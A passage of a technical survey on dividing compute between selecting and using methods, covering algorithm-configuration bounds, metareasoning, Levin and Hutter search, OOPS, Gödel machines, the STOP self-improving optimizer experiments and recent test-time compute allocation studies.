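All these bounds are on the number of runs, regardless of how long each one takes. Algorithm configuration, an older field, focuses on running time. Programs for hard problems such as scheduling can have dozens of settings that strongly affect their speed. A configurator tries combinations of settings, called configurations, on sample problems (instances) and looks for the one with the shortest average running time. Like an experimenter selecting improvers, it spends computing time on every test because it has to run the candidate.

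Let OPT be the average running time of the best of $n$ configurations. *LeapsAndBounds* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2018) explains why searching for the best one takes time at least proportional to $n \times \text{OPT}$. The search has to verify that no other configuration is much faster, so it must run each of them for about as long as the best one needs. Estimating an average to within a relative error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, which raises the minimum to $n \times \text{OPT}/\varepsilon^2$.

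Rare, very slow runs can make the search take much longer. A program that takes a million seconds on one instance in a million and no time on the others averages one second per instance, but a search must complete at least one million-second run before it can estimate that average. Making the slow runs rarer and longer can increase the search time without limit while keeping the average at one second.

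So the theory settles for less. A configuration $i$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-optimal if there is a cap $\theta$ on its running time such that

$$R_\theta(i) \leq (1+\varepsilon)\,\text{OPT} \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr[R(i) > \theta] \leq \delta,$$

where $R(i)$ is its running time on a random instance and $R_\theta(i)$ is the average when every run stops at $\theta$. In this definition $\delta$ is the share of instances that the search may cut off, and the chance that the guarantee fails has its own symbol, $\zeta$.

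The choice of $\delta$ can change which configuration counts as good. In an example from *Efficiency Through Procrastination* (Kleinberg, Leyton-Brown and Lucier, 2017), configuration A always takes 10 milliseconds. Configuration B takes 5 milliseconds on 80 percent of instances, 100 on another 10 percent and 1,000 on the rest, for an average of 114. A is better on average, but B also counts as good if the search may cut off 20 percent of instances.

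### How capping slow runs works

Many older configurators stop a challenger once it has run longer than the best configuration so far. They still have to run their first pick to the end. If one configuration takes a second and all the others take a day, the first pick will probably cost a day. Structured Procrastination, the method of Kleinberg and colleagues, avoids this by starting every configuration with a very short cap:

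1. Each configuration has a queue of random instances.
2. The method picks the configuration with the lowest average time so far, counting a capped run as if it had finished at its cap, and runs the next instance in that queue.
3. If the run does not finish, the method doubles the cap for that instance and puts it at the back of the queue.

The method therefore spends a long time on an instance only after it has failed to find an easier one for the same configuration. Repeating a run with doubled caps wastes little time, since caps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds add up to less than the next cap of 16. In the example above, the method favors B at a cap of 8 milliseconds, because B finishes most instances in 5 milliseconds and A finishes none. B's queue then fills up with hard instances, and its average rises as their caps double. The method then returns to A, which finishes every instance at the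 next cap, 16 milliseconds.

LeapsAndBounds is simpler. It starts with a guess $\theta$ for the best average time. In each phase, it runs every configuration on the same $b$ instances, with a total time limit of $b\theta$ per configuration. A configuration that reaches this limit must average at least $\theta$ per instance, so the method rejects it without finishing the remaining runs. If it rejects every configuration, it raises $\theta$ and starts a new phase.

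The table gives the search times as Weisz and colleagues state them. $\bar\kappa$ is the maximum running time, which Structured Procrastination requires as an input.

| | Search time, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Structured Procrastination, sufficient | $\text{OPT}\,\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\log\frac{n\log\bar\kappa}{\zeta\delta\varepsilon^2}$ |
| LeapsAndBounds, sufficient | $\text{OPT}\,\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\log\frac{n\log\text{OPT}}{\zeta}$ |
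| Any method, necessary in the worst case | $\text{OPT}\,\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\delta}$ |

Kleinberg and colleagues proved the lower bound and explained each factor. The search has to test all $n$ configurations. For each one, it takes about $1/\delta$ runs to get a slow run, and about $1/\varepsilon^2$ slow runs to estimate how often they occur.

In all three rows, the search time is proportional to the best candidate's running time. If the best configuration is twice as fast, the search takes about half as long, however slow the other candidates are. In the worst case, selection therefore takes about $n/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ times as long as one average run of the winner. For 25 candidates and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, that is 25,000 times as long, ignoring constant factors.

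Weisz and colleagues tested both methods on 972 configurations of minisat, a program that solves logical formulas, using recorded running times to simulate the search. They set $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 0.2. LeapsAndBounds needed 368.5 days of processor time if it could pause and resume runs and 933.5 if it had to restart them. Structured Procrastination needed 1,169 and 1,850 days, respectively. Both methods chose the same configuration, and both spent most of their time on fast configurations because they could reject slow ones early. If the chosen configuration saved ten seconds per run, it would have to run about 3.2 million times to recover the 368.5 days that even the shortest search took.

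The search time of LeapsAndBounds still depends on the uncapped average of the best configuration, which a few extreme runs can inflate. *CapsAndRuns* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2019) removes this dependence. It first estimates a separate cap for each configuration that only a small share of instances exceeds. It then compares the capped averages and drops a configuration once the evidence against it is strong enough. The search time therefore scales with the best capped average. If a program takes 10 seconds on 99 percent of instances and 10,000 seconds on the rest, its uncapped average is about 110 seconds, while its average with a 10-second cap is 10 seconds.

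None of these methods can guarantee finding the best configuration when there are too many to try. In that case, Kleinberg and colleagues test a random sample and aim to include at least one configuration from the top fraction $\gamma$. The chance that $n$ random picks all miss that fraction is at most $e^{-\gamma n}$, so 60 picks include one of the top 5 percent with 95 percent probability, and 25 picks do so with about 72 percent probability. They also let a model trained on earlier results propose half of the configurations. The same guarantee then requires $2n$ configurations instead of $n$, because only half are random.

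### From running time to usefulness

Average running time is hard to estimate because one run can be arbitrarily long. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2023), in *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, replace it with a utility $u(t)$ that falls from one towards zero as the running time $t$ grows. A very long run is then worth almost nothing, and its exact length hardly matters. With $m$ runs of each of $n$ configurations at a cap $\kappa$, the uncertainty about a configuration's expected utility is at most

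$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4n/\delta)}{2m}} + u(\kappa)\left(1 - F(\kappa)\right),$$

where $F(\kappa)$ is the share of runs that finish within the cap and $\delta$ is again the chance of failure. More runs shrink only the first term, while a longer cap shrinks the second.

The simplest procedure fixes a time cap $\kappa$ and runs each configuration $2\ln(2n/\delta)/(\varepsilon - u(\kappa))^2$ times to find one within $\varepsilon$ of the best. With 25 configurations, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each configuration needs 1,382 runs if a run that reaches the cap is worth nothing ($u(\kappa) = 0$), and 5,527 if it could still be worth 0.05. A cap that is too short therefore increases the number of runs needed, but lengthening it too far wastes time on each run.

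Graham and colleagues avoid this choice with a procedure called Utilitarian Procrastination. It starts with short caps, doubles a configuration's cap once the error from capping exceeds the error from sampling, and drops configurations that are clearly worse. In their experiments, it was much faster than the simple procedure with a badly chosen cap, though a well-chosen cap was hard to beat. Its formal guarantee is weaker, and in the same example requires about 21,900 runs of a configuration that is never dropped. Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown made COUP, a later procedure of this kind, competitive with widely used configurators that offer no guarantees (*Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, 2025).

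### Which assumptions fail for language-model improvers

Capping works for running time because a run that is unfinished after ten seconds is certain to take more than ten. But an improver is scored on the quality of its final solution, which can be good even if its solution halfway through is poor. An improver that explores widely at first may look bad at half its budget and still score highest. Many of STOP's improvers also use their whole allowance of model calls, so there are few unusually slow candidates to cut off.

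The bounds also assume that test tasks and later tasks are independent draws from one fixed distribution. But developers usually choose a benchmark by hand, reuse it for months and then apply the winner to different work, sometimes with a newer model. Running the benchmark more times reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct this mismatch.

The assumption that scores lie between zero and one can also fail. In an early version of STOP's parity task, some programs returned their predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the utility function computed an accuracy of over 1,000 percent. Running that test more times would still have selected the wrong program.

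Graham and colleagues cite an earlier lower bound, independent of running time, on the number of runs needed to choose among options with noisy scores. Ruling out an option that is worse than the best by a clear gap $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ runs, and only near-ties take $1/\varepsilon^2$. A candidate improver that is 50 points worse than the best thus needs about one twenty-fifth as many runs as one that is 10 points worse. An experimenter who gives every candidate the same number of runs, as STOP does, uses many of them on improvers that a few runs would have ruled out.

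## Earlier theory on dividing time between searching and using

In the calculations so far, selection has its own budget, separate from the budget of each later use. Between the 1970s and the early 2000s, researchers worked on a harder version of the problem, in which one program has to look for better methods and solve its tasks within the same limited time, so every step of the search delays the answer.

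### The value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated thinking as an action like any other, which takes time and may or may not be worth it. They developed the idea in the article *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and in the book *Do the Right Thing*. Let $\alpha$ be the option that looks best now and $\alpha_S$ the option that will look best after a computation $S$. The value of the computation is

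$$V(S) = E\left[U(\alpha_S) - U(\alpha)\right] - C(S),$$

where $U$ is the utility of an option and $C(S)$ is the cost of the time the computation takes. A program should go on thinking only while some available computation has a positive value. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of the book, lists two kinds of computation to avoid: those whose time costs more than they gain, and those that cannot make a difference.

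A test run of an improver is a computation in this sense. Suppose improver A scores 60 points, and a new improver B is equally likely to score 50 or 66. Without a test, A is the better choice because B's average is 58. A test that reveals B's true score gains 6 points half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3 points per use. If a point is worth one cent and the test costs three dollars, the test is worth its cost when the chosen improver will run more than 100 times. If B's possible scores were 50 and 59, the test would be worthless because A would be the better choice either way.

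*Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) credits Russell and Wefald with recognizing that choosing the best computations can be harder than the original problem. They therefore used a shortcut, in which the program values each computation as if it had to act immediately afterwards. This can end a search too early. If the program currently prefers A, one noisy run of B may be too little evidence to change its choice and so have no value by itself, even though 20 runs together would be worth doing.

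When a solution improves gradually, the rule is to stop when the next second would add exactly as much value as the delay subtracts. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) works through an example in which the solution's value after $t$ seconds is $1 - e^{-0.1t}$ and each second of delay subtracts $c$. At $c = 0.04$, the best stopping time is 9.16 seconds and the net value is 0.23. Doubling $c$ to 0.08 reduces the best stopping time to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02.

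Horvitz and Breese also consider a program that can plan before solving a problem, which makes the solving faster. If $P(t_m)$ is the solving time after $t_m$ minutes of planning, the total time is $t_m + P(t_m)$ plus a small fixed time for deciding how long to plan. The total is smallest when $P'(t_m) = -1$, where one more minute of planning would save one minute of solving.

Their model covers a single use. If the same plan is used for $n$ tasks, the condition becomes $n P'(t_m) = -1$, so a plan that will be used more is worth more planning time. The table uses an illustrative solving time of $100/(1 + t_m)$ minutes, which is 100 minutes without planning.

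| Uses | Best planning time | Solving time per use | Total time | Total without planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 19 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 100 | 99 minutes | 1 minute | 199 minutes | 10,000 minutes |
| 10,000 | 999 minutes | 6 seconds | 1,999 minutes | 1,000,000 minutes |

Planning should take slightly less time than solving for a single use, and 99 times as long as one solution for 100 uses. In this model too, the economic argument for a fast improver depends on reuse. The exact figures depend on the assumed curve, and with improvers nobody knows in advance how much another hour of search will gain.

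### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin's method needs no such forecast. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, Levin (1973) stated without proof that every problem whose solutions are easy to check has an algorithm whose running time is the best possible, up to a constant factor and an added term that depends on the length of the problem. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes such a search, which runs all possible programs in parallel, checks their outputs, and stops at the first correct solution. A program $p$ of length $l(p)$ bits gets a share $2^{-l(p)}$ of the time.

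Suppose the programs have the codes 0, 10, 110 and so on. No code is the beginning of another, so their shares of the time sum to at most one. The three-bit program 110 gets one eighth of the time. If it can find and check a solution in 1,000 steps, the search ends after at most 8,000. On a larger instance where it needs a million steps, the search takes at most eight million. The factor stays at eight because the program does not get longer when the problem gets larger. A longer program can still finish first if it is fast enough. A ten-bit program gets one step in 1,024, so it would finish first on the smaller instance if it needed seven steps or fewer.

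In general the search time is at most

$$2^{l(p)} \cdot \text{time}_p^+(x)$$

for every program $p$ that solves the problem $x$, where $\text{time}_p^+(x)$ includes checking the result. The factor is constant, but it doubles with every bit. The next table shows the upper limit on search time when the program itself would need one microsecond.

| Length of the program | Factor | Longest search time |
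|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 100 bits | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $4 \times 10^{16}$ years |

One hundred bits are about 12 characters of ordinary text. For a 2,000-character improver with 100 possible symbols per character, the factor is around $10^{4000}$. This factor applies again to every new problem because the search stores nothing from the last one.

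In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, based on a 2021 talk, Levin says it is an open question whether the factor has to be so large. He points out that humans prove difficult theorems with brains that evolved for other purposes, and suspects that they have efficient general methods of guessing. The choice of programming language matters greatly, because each wasted bit doubles the time. Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, made the method usable by giving short codes to programs built from a few powerful instructions for the problem at hand.

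Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, tested a version of Levin's search in a maze with 952 free squares. The agent could sense only whether the squares in front of and beside it were free. The search had nine instructions to build programs from, such as walking until the left side is free and then turning left. It took 97 million steps to find a four-instruction program that follows a shortest path of 127 steps, or about 767,000 search steps for each step of the path. Random search did not reach the goal within a billion steps.

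In versions like this one, a program's probability $P(p)$ replaces $2^{-l(p)}$, so the factor is $1/P(p)$. The maze program had a probability of about one in 3.8 million. A language model that writes candidate programs greatly raises the probability of useful ones. If one in 25 of its proposals is a good improver, the search needs about 25 attempts on average. But relying on the model this way means giving up Levin's guarantee for programs it is very unlikely to write.

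### Hutter's algorithm and the large additive constant

Hutter removed the large factor from the running time of the program that the search finds. His algorithm starts from a known but possibly slow program or a formal definition of the problem, and looks for a faster equivalent. Testing cannot establish that two programs agree on every input, so the algorithm searches for proofs. It runs three processes at once:

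1. The first gets 10 percent of the time. It goes through all possible proofs and lists every program that provably computes the right function within a provable time limit.
2. The second also gets 10 percent. It computes the time limits of the listed programs for the current input, and so identifies the one with the lowest limit.
3. The third gets 80 percent. It runs the program that currently has the lowest limit, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, until the program finishes.

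For any program $p$ with a provable time limit $t_p(x)$, the total running time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to compute the limit, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ do not depend on the input $x$.

The factor of five comes from the third process. It starts again each time its step limit doubles, because a faster program may have been found. The last run may get up to twice as many steps as the program needs, and all the earlier runs together take fewer steps than the last one, so the process takes at most $4\,t_p(x)$ steps. Since it gets 80 percent of the time, the total time is at most $4\,t_p(x)/0.8 = 5\,t_p(x)$.

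Suppose someone gives Hutter's algorithm the standard method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, which takes about $2n^3$ operations. A faster method, known since 1969, takes $cn^{2.81}$ operations for some constant $c$. The algorithm would find the faster method without help and take at most $5cn^{2.81}$ steps plus lower-order terms.

The constant $c_p$, which covers the search for the proof, can be very large. If the shortest proof is $l$ bits long, the search may have to check almost $2^{l+1}$ proofs before reaching it, and $c_p$ is on the order of $40 \cdot 2^{l+1} \cdot l^2$. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, this exceeds $10^{302}$ steps. The other constant, $d_p$, grows exponentially with the combined length of the program and its time limit. Hutter calls the bounds on both constants "tremendous".

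He also notes that the first process does not depend on the input. If the algorithm keeps its place in the list of proofs, it spends time $c_p$ only once, however many inputs follow. Leaving aside the time spent computing time limits, the average time over $n$ uses is then at most $c_p/n + 5\,t_p$, which has the same form as the average cost of an improver in STOP. The theorem therefore supports spending time on selection when the result will be used many times. But no realistic number of uses can make up for $10^{302}$ steps, and the algorithm does not help with poorly specified problems, where there is nothing exact to prove.

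### Splitting time between old programs and new ones

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked with Hutter, regarded both methods as academic exercises, because constants above $2^{500}$ are meaningless in this universe. His alternative from 2002, described by Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, reduces the constant by reusing what earlier searches found. The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, receives a series of tasks. For each new task it does the following:

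1. It sets a small time limit $T$.
2. It spends up to $T/2$ on the most recent successful program and on longer programs that begin with it. These need tests only on the new task, because their first part already solves the earlier ones.
3. It spends up to $T/2$ on fresh programs, which have to solve all the tasks so far. They may call or copy any stored program.
4. If neither half produces a solution, it doubles $T$ and repeats both. Otherwise it stores the successful program permanently and moves on to the next task.

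Within each half, OOPS divides the time among programs according to their probability, as in Levin's search. If some program $p$ solves the task in $k$ steps, OOPS finds a solution within about $8k/P(p)$ steps. The 8 is the product of three factors of two that OOPS may lose by splitting the time in half, doubling the time limit, and undoing the changes that failed programs made in memory. Stored programs can make the factor $1/P(p)$ much smaller, since a short program that calls a stored one can replace a long one.

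Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks has to be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In a week, OOPS could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks. He then started it on an easier task, writing a row of ones followed by an equally long row of twos, and it found a general program in about 0.3 days. Within another two to three days it found a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks. That program begins by raising the probability of instructions that appeared in the earlier solution, which made the search about 1,000 times faster.

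This run also shows how large a puzzle must be before using the program takes as many steps as finding it. OOPS had taken 541 billion steps in total when it found the general Hanoi program. Solving the puzzle with 30 disks then took 33 billion steps, and each further disk doubles the number, so a puzzle with 34 disks would take about 528 billion, nearly as many as OOPS had taken before the discovery. For much larger puzzles, the search adds little to the total number of steps.

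Once OOPS has found the best possible solver, it wastes at most half of all later time looking for a faster one. The same rule can limit the resources used to select improvers. In the earlier STOP example, one use takes 25 samples and a round of selection takes 3,150. A user who devoted one sample to selection for each sample of ordinary use would complete the first round after 126 uses and almost eight rounds after 1,000. The total would never exceed twice the number of samples needed for the uses alone, even if selection found nothing. However, the user would find a good improver later than if they completed selection first.

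The guarantee does not cover the choice of tasks. OOPS cannot generate its own series of easier tasks, and Schmidhuber warns that solving a badly chosen series can take longer than solving the final task directly.

### Keeping a change only while it pays

A learner can also change itself first and find out afterwards whether the change was worth it. The success-story algorithm of Schmidhuber and colleagues does this for a learner that has one continuous life and receives rewards along the way. The clock never stops, so time spent on learning and testing counts in full. Before each change to its policy, the rules by which it chooses actions, the learner stores the old version. From time to time it runs this check:

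1. It calculates the average reward per unit of time since the latest change that is still in force.
2. It calculates the same average since the change before that, or since the start of its life if there is none.
3. If the first average is higher, the latest change stays. If not, the learner restores the old policy and checks the next most recent change in the same way.

Let $R(t)$ be the total reward up to time $t$, and let $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_m$ be the starting times of the changes that survive. After every check,

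$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t) - R(t_1)}{t - t_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t) - R(t_m)}{t - t_m}.$$

Suppose a learner earns one point per hour for 100 hours. It then spends 20 hours changing itself, earning nothing, and afterwards earns 1.5 points per hour. By hour 150 it has earned 45 points in the 50 hours since the change began, or 0.9 per hour, compared with 0.97 per hour over its whole life, so a check at this time would undo the change. By hour 200 it has earned 120 points since the change began, or 1.2 per hour, compared with 1.1 over its whole life, so a check would keep the change. The change breaks even at hour 160, when the extra half point per hour has made up for the 20 points lost while the learner was changing itself. The check is a break-even calculation using measured losses and gains, and it can undo a good change if it comes too early.

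Schmidhuber and colleagues tried this in a maze with seven goals, giving the learner progressively harder sets of goals. After each success, the learner made the instructions of the successful program more probable in later searches. When it kept its experience from one set of goals to the next, all the searches together took 1.82 million steps without the success-story algorithm and 873,000 with it. At the end, 63 changes to the probabilities were still in force with the algorithm, compared with 996 without it. These totals are for each method's best learning rate out of 95 tried, and they exclude the steps spent trying the others. The success-story algorithm was less sensitive to the learning rate and solved all the tasks in acceptable time at every rate tried.

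The guarantee covers only the results recorded so far. Each change is measured once, and that measurement may reflect luck or a run of easy tasks, so the statistical problems of selection remain. The algorithm does not ensure that the learner finds the best policy or improves at any particular speed.

### The Gödel machine

In the design that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed, the program considers the whole rest of its life before it makes a change. A Gödel machine runs an ordinary problem solver and, alongside it, a search for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect before its life ends. The machine may rewrite any part of its software, including the proof search, but only after it has proved that

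$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep running the current program}).$$

The comparison between switching to a rewrite and staying with the current program counts the time that computation takes. Suppose the machine earns one point per hour, and a rewrite would take 50 hours, during which it earns nothing, and then double the rate. Switching yields more points only if more than 100 hours remain. With 1,000 hours left, switching yields 1,900 points and staying yields 1,000. With 80 hours left, switching yields 60 and staying yields 80.

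Keeping the current program also means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes every better rewrite that the search might find later. Suppose the rewrite in the example would delete the proof search, and that ten more hours of searching would produce another rewrite that triples the rate at once. With 1,000 hours left, waiting would yield 2,980 points, so the machine could not prove that switching now was better. Schmidhuber derives his global optimality theorem from this property of the test. If the axioms are consistent, executing a rewrite that passes the test has a higher utility than waiting for the search to produce an alternative. The theorem does not show that the result is the best program anyone could write.

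This lets the machine improve how it divides its time. One of the simplest rewrites Schmidhuber describes changes only how much time goes to the proof search and how much to the task. The machine may also drop a long preparation phase. For example, if repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward, a short proof may show that the machine should stop preparing and start pressing. The preparation time would be a constant in Hutter's bound, but all of it counts in the utility function.

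The machine may never find a rewrite. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and these may include statements that certain rewrites are useful. The initial proof search is also a form of Levin's search, and the same kind of factor slows it, $1/P(w)$ for a method $w$ that produces the proof. The machine can replace this search with a faster one, but it has to find the first proof with the slow search, and it may run out of time before it does.

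A proof that a change is worthwhile can save a great deal of testing. Measuring the change's value over a learner's whole lifetime would take that lifetime, whereas checking a finished proof usually takes little time. For an improver that queries a language model, such a proof would have to cover the model's answers on unseen tasks. STOP therefore selects improvers by running them, and so do the more recent agents named after the Gödel machine.

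## Spending one budget on repeated improvement within a run

When a user applies an improver twice, as in $I(u, I(u, s, L), L)$, and each run may draw 25 samples, the two runs may draw 50 in total. A single run with a budget of 50 samples can do the same thing if its program contains the code of $I$, calls it on the starting solution with 25 samples, and calls it again on the result with the other 25. If the single run also has the two runs' combined allowance of utility calls and running time, its results are exactly as good. So the best improver with the combined budget is at least as good as the best one that a user runs twice.

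A program that repeats the improvement within one run may also be better than one that a user reruns, because it chooses its own depth (how many passes it makes in sequence) and breadth (how many samples it draws in each pass). With 50 samples, it can make ten passes of five or one pass of 50, and it can choose how to spend the remaining samples after seeing the first scores. It can also keep the second-best solution from the first pass, which a user who carries forward only the best one would lose. This argument proves that such a program exists, but a search still has to find it.

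### What repetition from outside can add

Outside repetition can give the model a fresh context, without the text of its earlier attempts. This makes no difference in STOP, where the model sees only the current prompt at each call. It matters for agents that work in one long conversation, because the model reprocesses all the earlier text at every step. *CHART* (2026) compares two agents with the same budget of about 25 searches. One searched once per step, and the other made about four searches at a time. The one-at-a-time agent processed 2.5 times as many input tokens and solved only six fewer of the 150 test questions (4 percentage points). But an improver can also get a fresh context internally, by opening a new conversation for each pass and copying only the best solution into it.

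An independent check is harder to reproduce inside an improver. STOP's seed improver can return a solution worse than the one it received, so applying it a second time can undo the gains from the first. An outside program that scores both versions and keeps the better one prevents this. An improver can include the same comparison, but then the model may rewrite it.

If users will apply an improver several times, it should be tested that way. Zelikman and colleagues point out that their guarantee for new tasks also covers repeated use, provided the improver is applied the same number of times in testing.

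### Why two steps can beat one

Suppose a good solution requires two steps, one after the other, and a sample that attempts one step succeeds with probability 0.2. A sample that attempts both at once succeeds with probability 0.04. With 25 such samples, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.04)^{25} \approx 0.64.$$

If the improver instead spends 12 samples on the first step, keeps a success and spends the other 13 on the second step, the chance is

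$$(1 - 0.8^{12})(1 - 0.8^{13}) \approx 0.88.$$

It can do better by drawing one sample at a time and moving on to the second step as soon as the first works. It then needs only two successes anywhere among the 25 samples, which happens 97 percent of the time. The next table extends the example to other numbers of steps.

| Steps needed | All steps in every sample | Samples divided equally in advance | Moving on after each success |
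|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 64% | 88% | 97% |
| 3 | 18% | 60% | 90% |

Repetition doesn't help with a one-step problem. For the others, moving on after each success gives the best chance of solving the problem but may take up to 25 model calls in a row. Batches are a good compromise. STOP's sandbox experiment allowed five calls of five samples each. Within those limits, an improver that moves on after any successful batch solves the two-step problem 96 percent of the time.

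All of this depends on a utility that scores a solution with only the first step done higher than a failure. Otherwise, the improver can only pick one of the 12 first-step candidates at random. It picks a good one 20 percent of the time, so its overall chance of success falls to 19 percent, compared with 64 percent for attempting both steps at once. A utility can also mislead the improver by giving a high score to a halfway solution that can't be developed into a full one.

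In STOP, GPT-4 sometimes wrote improvers that split a program into its functions and tried to improve them one at a time. Checking intermediate results also uses some of the budget, and checking all of them may be wasteful. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) reports an experiment on mathematics problems in which checking every intermediate state took 64 verifier calls and gave 45.0 percent accuracy, while checking selectively took 54 calls and gave 51.8 percent.

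### What STOP's experiments found

In 2023, Zelikman and colleagues ran STOP five times with GPT-4 on learning parity with noise. The average score on new instances rose over one to three rounds. For comparison, a single attempt without scoring reached 57.7 percent, or 49.6 percent counting attempts that ended in an error. A greedy improver, which rewrites its best solution until the budget runs out, reached 64.2 percent.

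The seed improver started at about 61 percent. The greedy improver, a simple hand-written loop, gains about three points over that without any self-improvement. If an evolved improver beats the seed, part of its lead may come from using more of its allowance, so the greedy improver is the more informative comparison.

The same caution applies to the transfer test on five other tasks, listed here by how far the evolved improver beat the seed:

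| Task | Starting solution | Seed improver | Improver after four rounds | Lead over the seed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% | 53.9 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% | 22.4 |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% | 15.5 |
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% | 12.4 |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% | 1.5 |

On string grid distance, a problem from a programming competition, the seed improver added less than half a point and the evolved one added almost 13. The comparison leaves out the greedy improver, so it's unclear how much of these gains a plain loop would have achieved.

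Weaker models made their improvers worse on average. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3 percent. Some of its ideas, such as replacing random strings in a few lines, did little damage to a short parity program but ruined the improver's own code. When most proposals were harmful, selection sometimes favored an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged, and progress stopped. Scores fell more slowly with Mixtral, an open model, partly because most of its changes were small and harmless, such as edits to the documentation.

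### An improver that manages its own allowance

One improver, produced after ten rounds, divides its budget explicitly:

1. It reads its remaining allowance from the model object, scores the starting solution and fills a list of three best solutions with copies of it.
2. It requests batches of rewrites. With a probability that starts at 0.1 it explores, by raising the temperature so that the answers vary more. Otherwise it exploits what it has, at the normal temperature.
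3. It scores the rewrites, adds better ones to the list and keeps the top three.
4. It counts how many gains came from exploring and how many from exploiting, and adjusts the probability of exploring to match. It also lowers the temperature over time.
5. It stops when the allowance runs out or after three passes without a gain, and returns the best solution on the list.

Unlike the seed improver, this program never returns a solution that scored lower than the one it received. Keeping three solutions also means it does not depend on a single one that looks promising early but then fails to improve. Stopping early saves money for the user, but STOP's selection does not reward this.

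The program may waste part of its budget because it subtracts the number of answers in each batch from its allowance. If the allowance counts requests, as in the limits given to GPT-4, a single request for six answers would reduce an allowance of six to zero, leaving five requests unused.

Other improvers divided the budget differently. The most common design was beam search, which keeps the best few solutions and expands each of them. Some explored less as the budget ran down. Others treated the choice among candidates as a bandit problem, in which a program must find the best of several options from noisy scores.

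### Dividing a budget between new attempts, revision and checking

Researchers have since studied the same choice for language models in general. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues divided compute between parallel attempts and revision according to each question's predicted difficulty. More recent methods choose how to divide it during the run. AB-MCTS, summarized in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026), builds a tree of solutions and chooses at every point whether to write a new candidate or refine an old one. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each option based on the scores so far and picks the option with the highest value.

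Without an outside check, revision quickly runs out of useful changes. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had small models revise their answers to mathematics problems. The prompt was fixed and there was no randomness, so once a revision reproduced its input exactly, all further revisions would too. At that point, their method starts a new attempt, and it returns the answer that most attempts agree on. The first revision changed nothing in 49 percent of attempts, and answers rarely changed after the fourth. The method solved 84.6 percent of the 500 problems in MATH500, compared with 81.5 percent when it did not replace finished attempts with new ones.

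Plain majority voting over independent attempts did as well as revision on three of five mathematics benchmarks with the same compute, and up to 7.3 points better on the other two. The benefit of revision was speed, because a model can verify reused text in parallel instead of writing it again word by word. On part of MATH500, revision took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 for voting. A separate self-critique step lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 1.5 points and made no clear difference elsewhere. Bilal and colleagues conclude that revision is worth the compute only where it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. Where it made more answers wrong than it corrected, voting was better by 8.7 points on average.

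Training can make self-checking more useful. *SVR* (2026) trains a model to judge its own answer and state its confidence, and uses both to decide when to stop. The trained model averaged fewer than four turns and beat every fixed number of turns up to ten.

A reliable external check makes a second attempt more valuable. *ReAPO* (2026) compares independent attempts with pairs in which the model can try again after a verifier rejects its first answer. Independent attempts did slightly better when the budget allowed only a few. At large budgets, the pairs needed roughly 1,200 responses to match the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts, about 1.7 times fewer. Success meant that at least one attempt was correct, so the result applies only where there is a way to identify the correct attempt.

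A weak check can make extra attempts useless or harmful. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) tests this on translating questions into database queries. With GPT-4o-mini, drawing three candidates and taking the first that returned any result scored 0.373, below the 0.418 for a single attempt. Correcting one query with feedback from the database scored 0.438 on the same budget. The three candidates were also sampled at a higher temperature, so the selection rule may not explain the whole loss. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) notes that a second attempt adds nothing in majority voting, because if the two answers differ, the vote is tied and the earlier answer wins.

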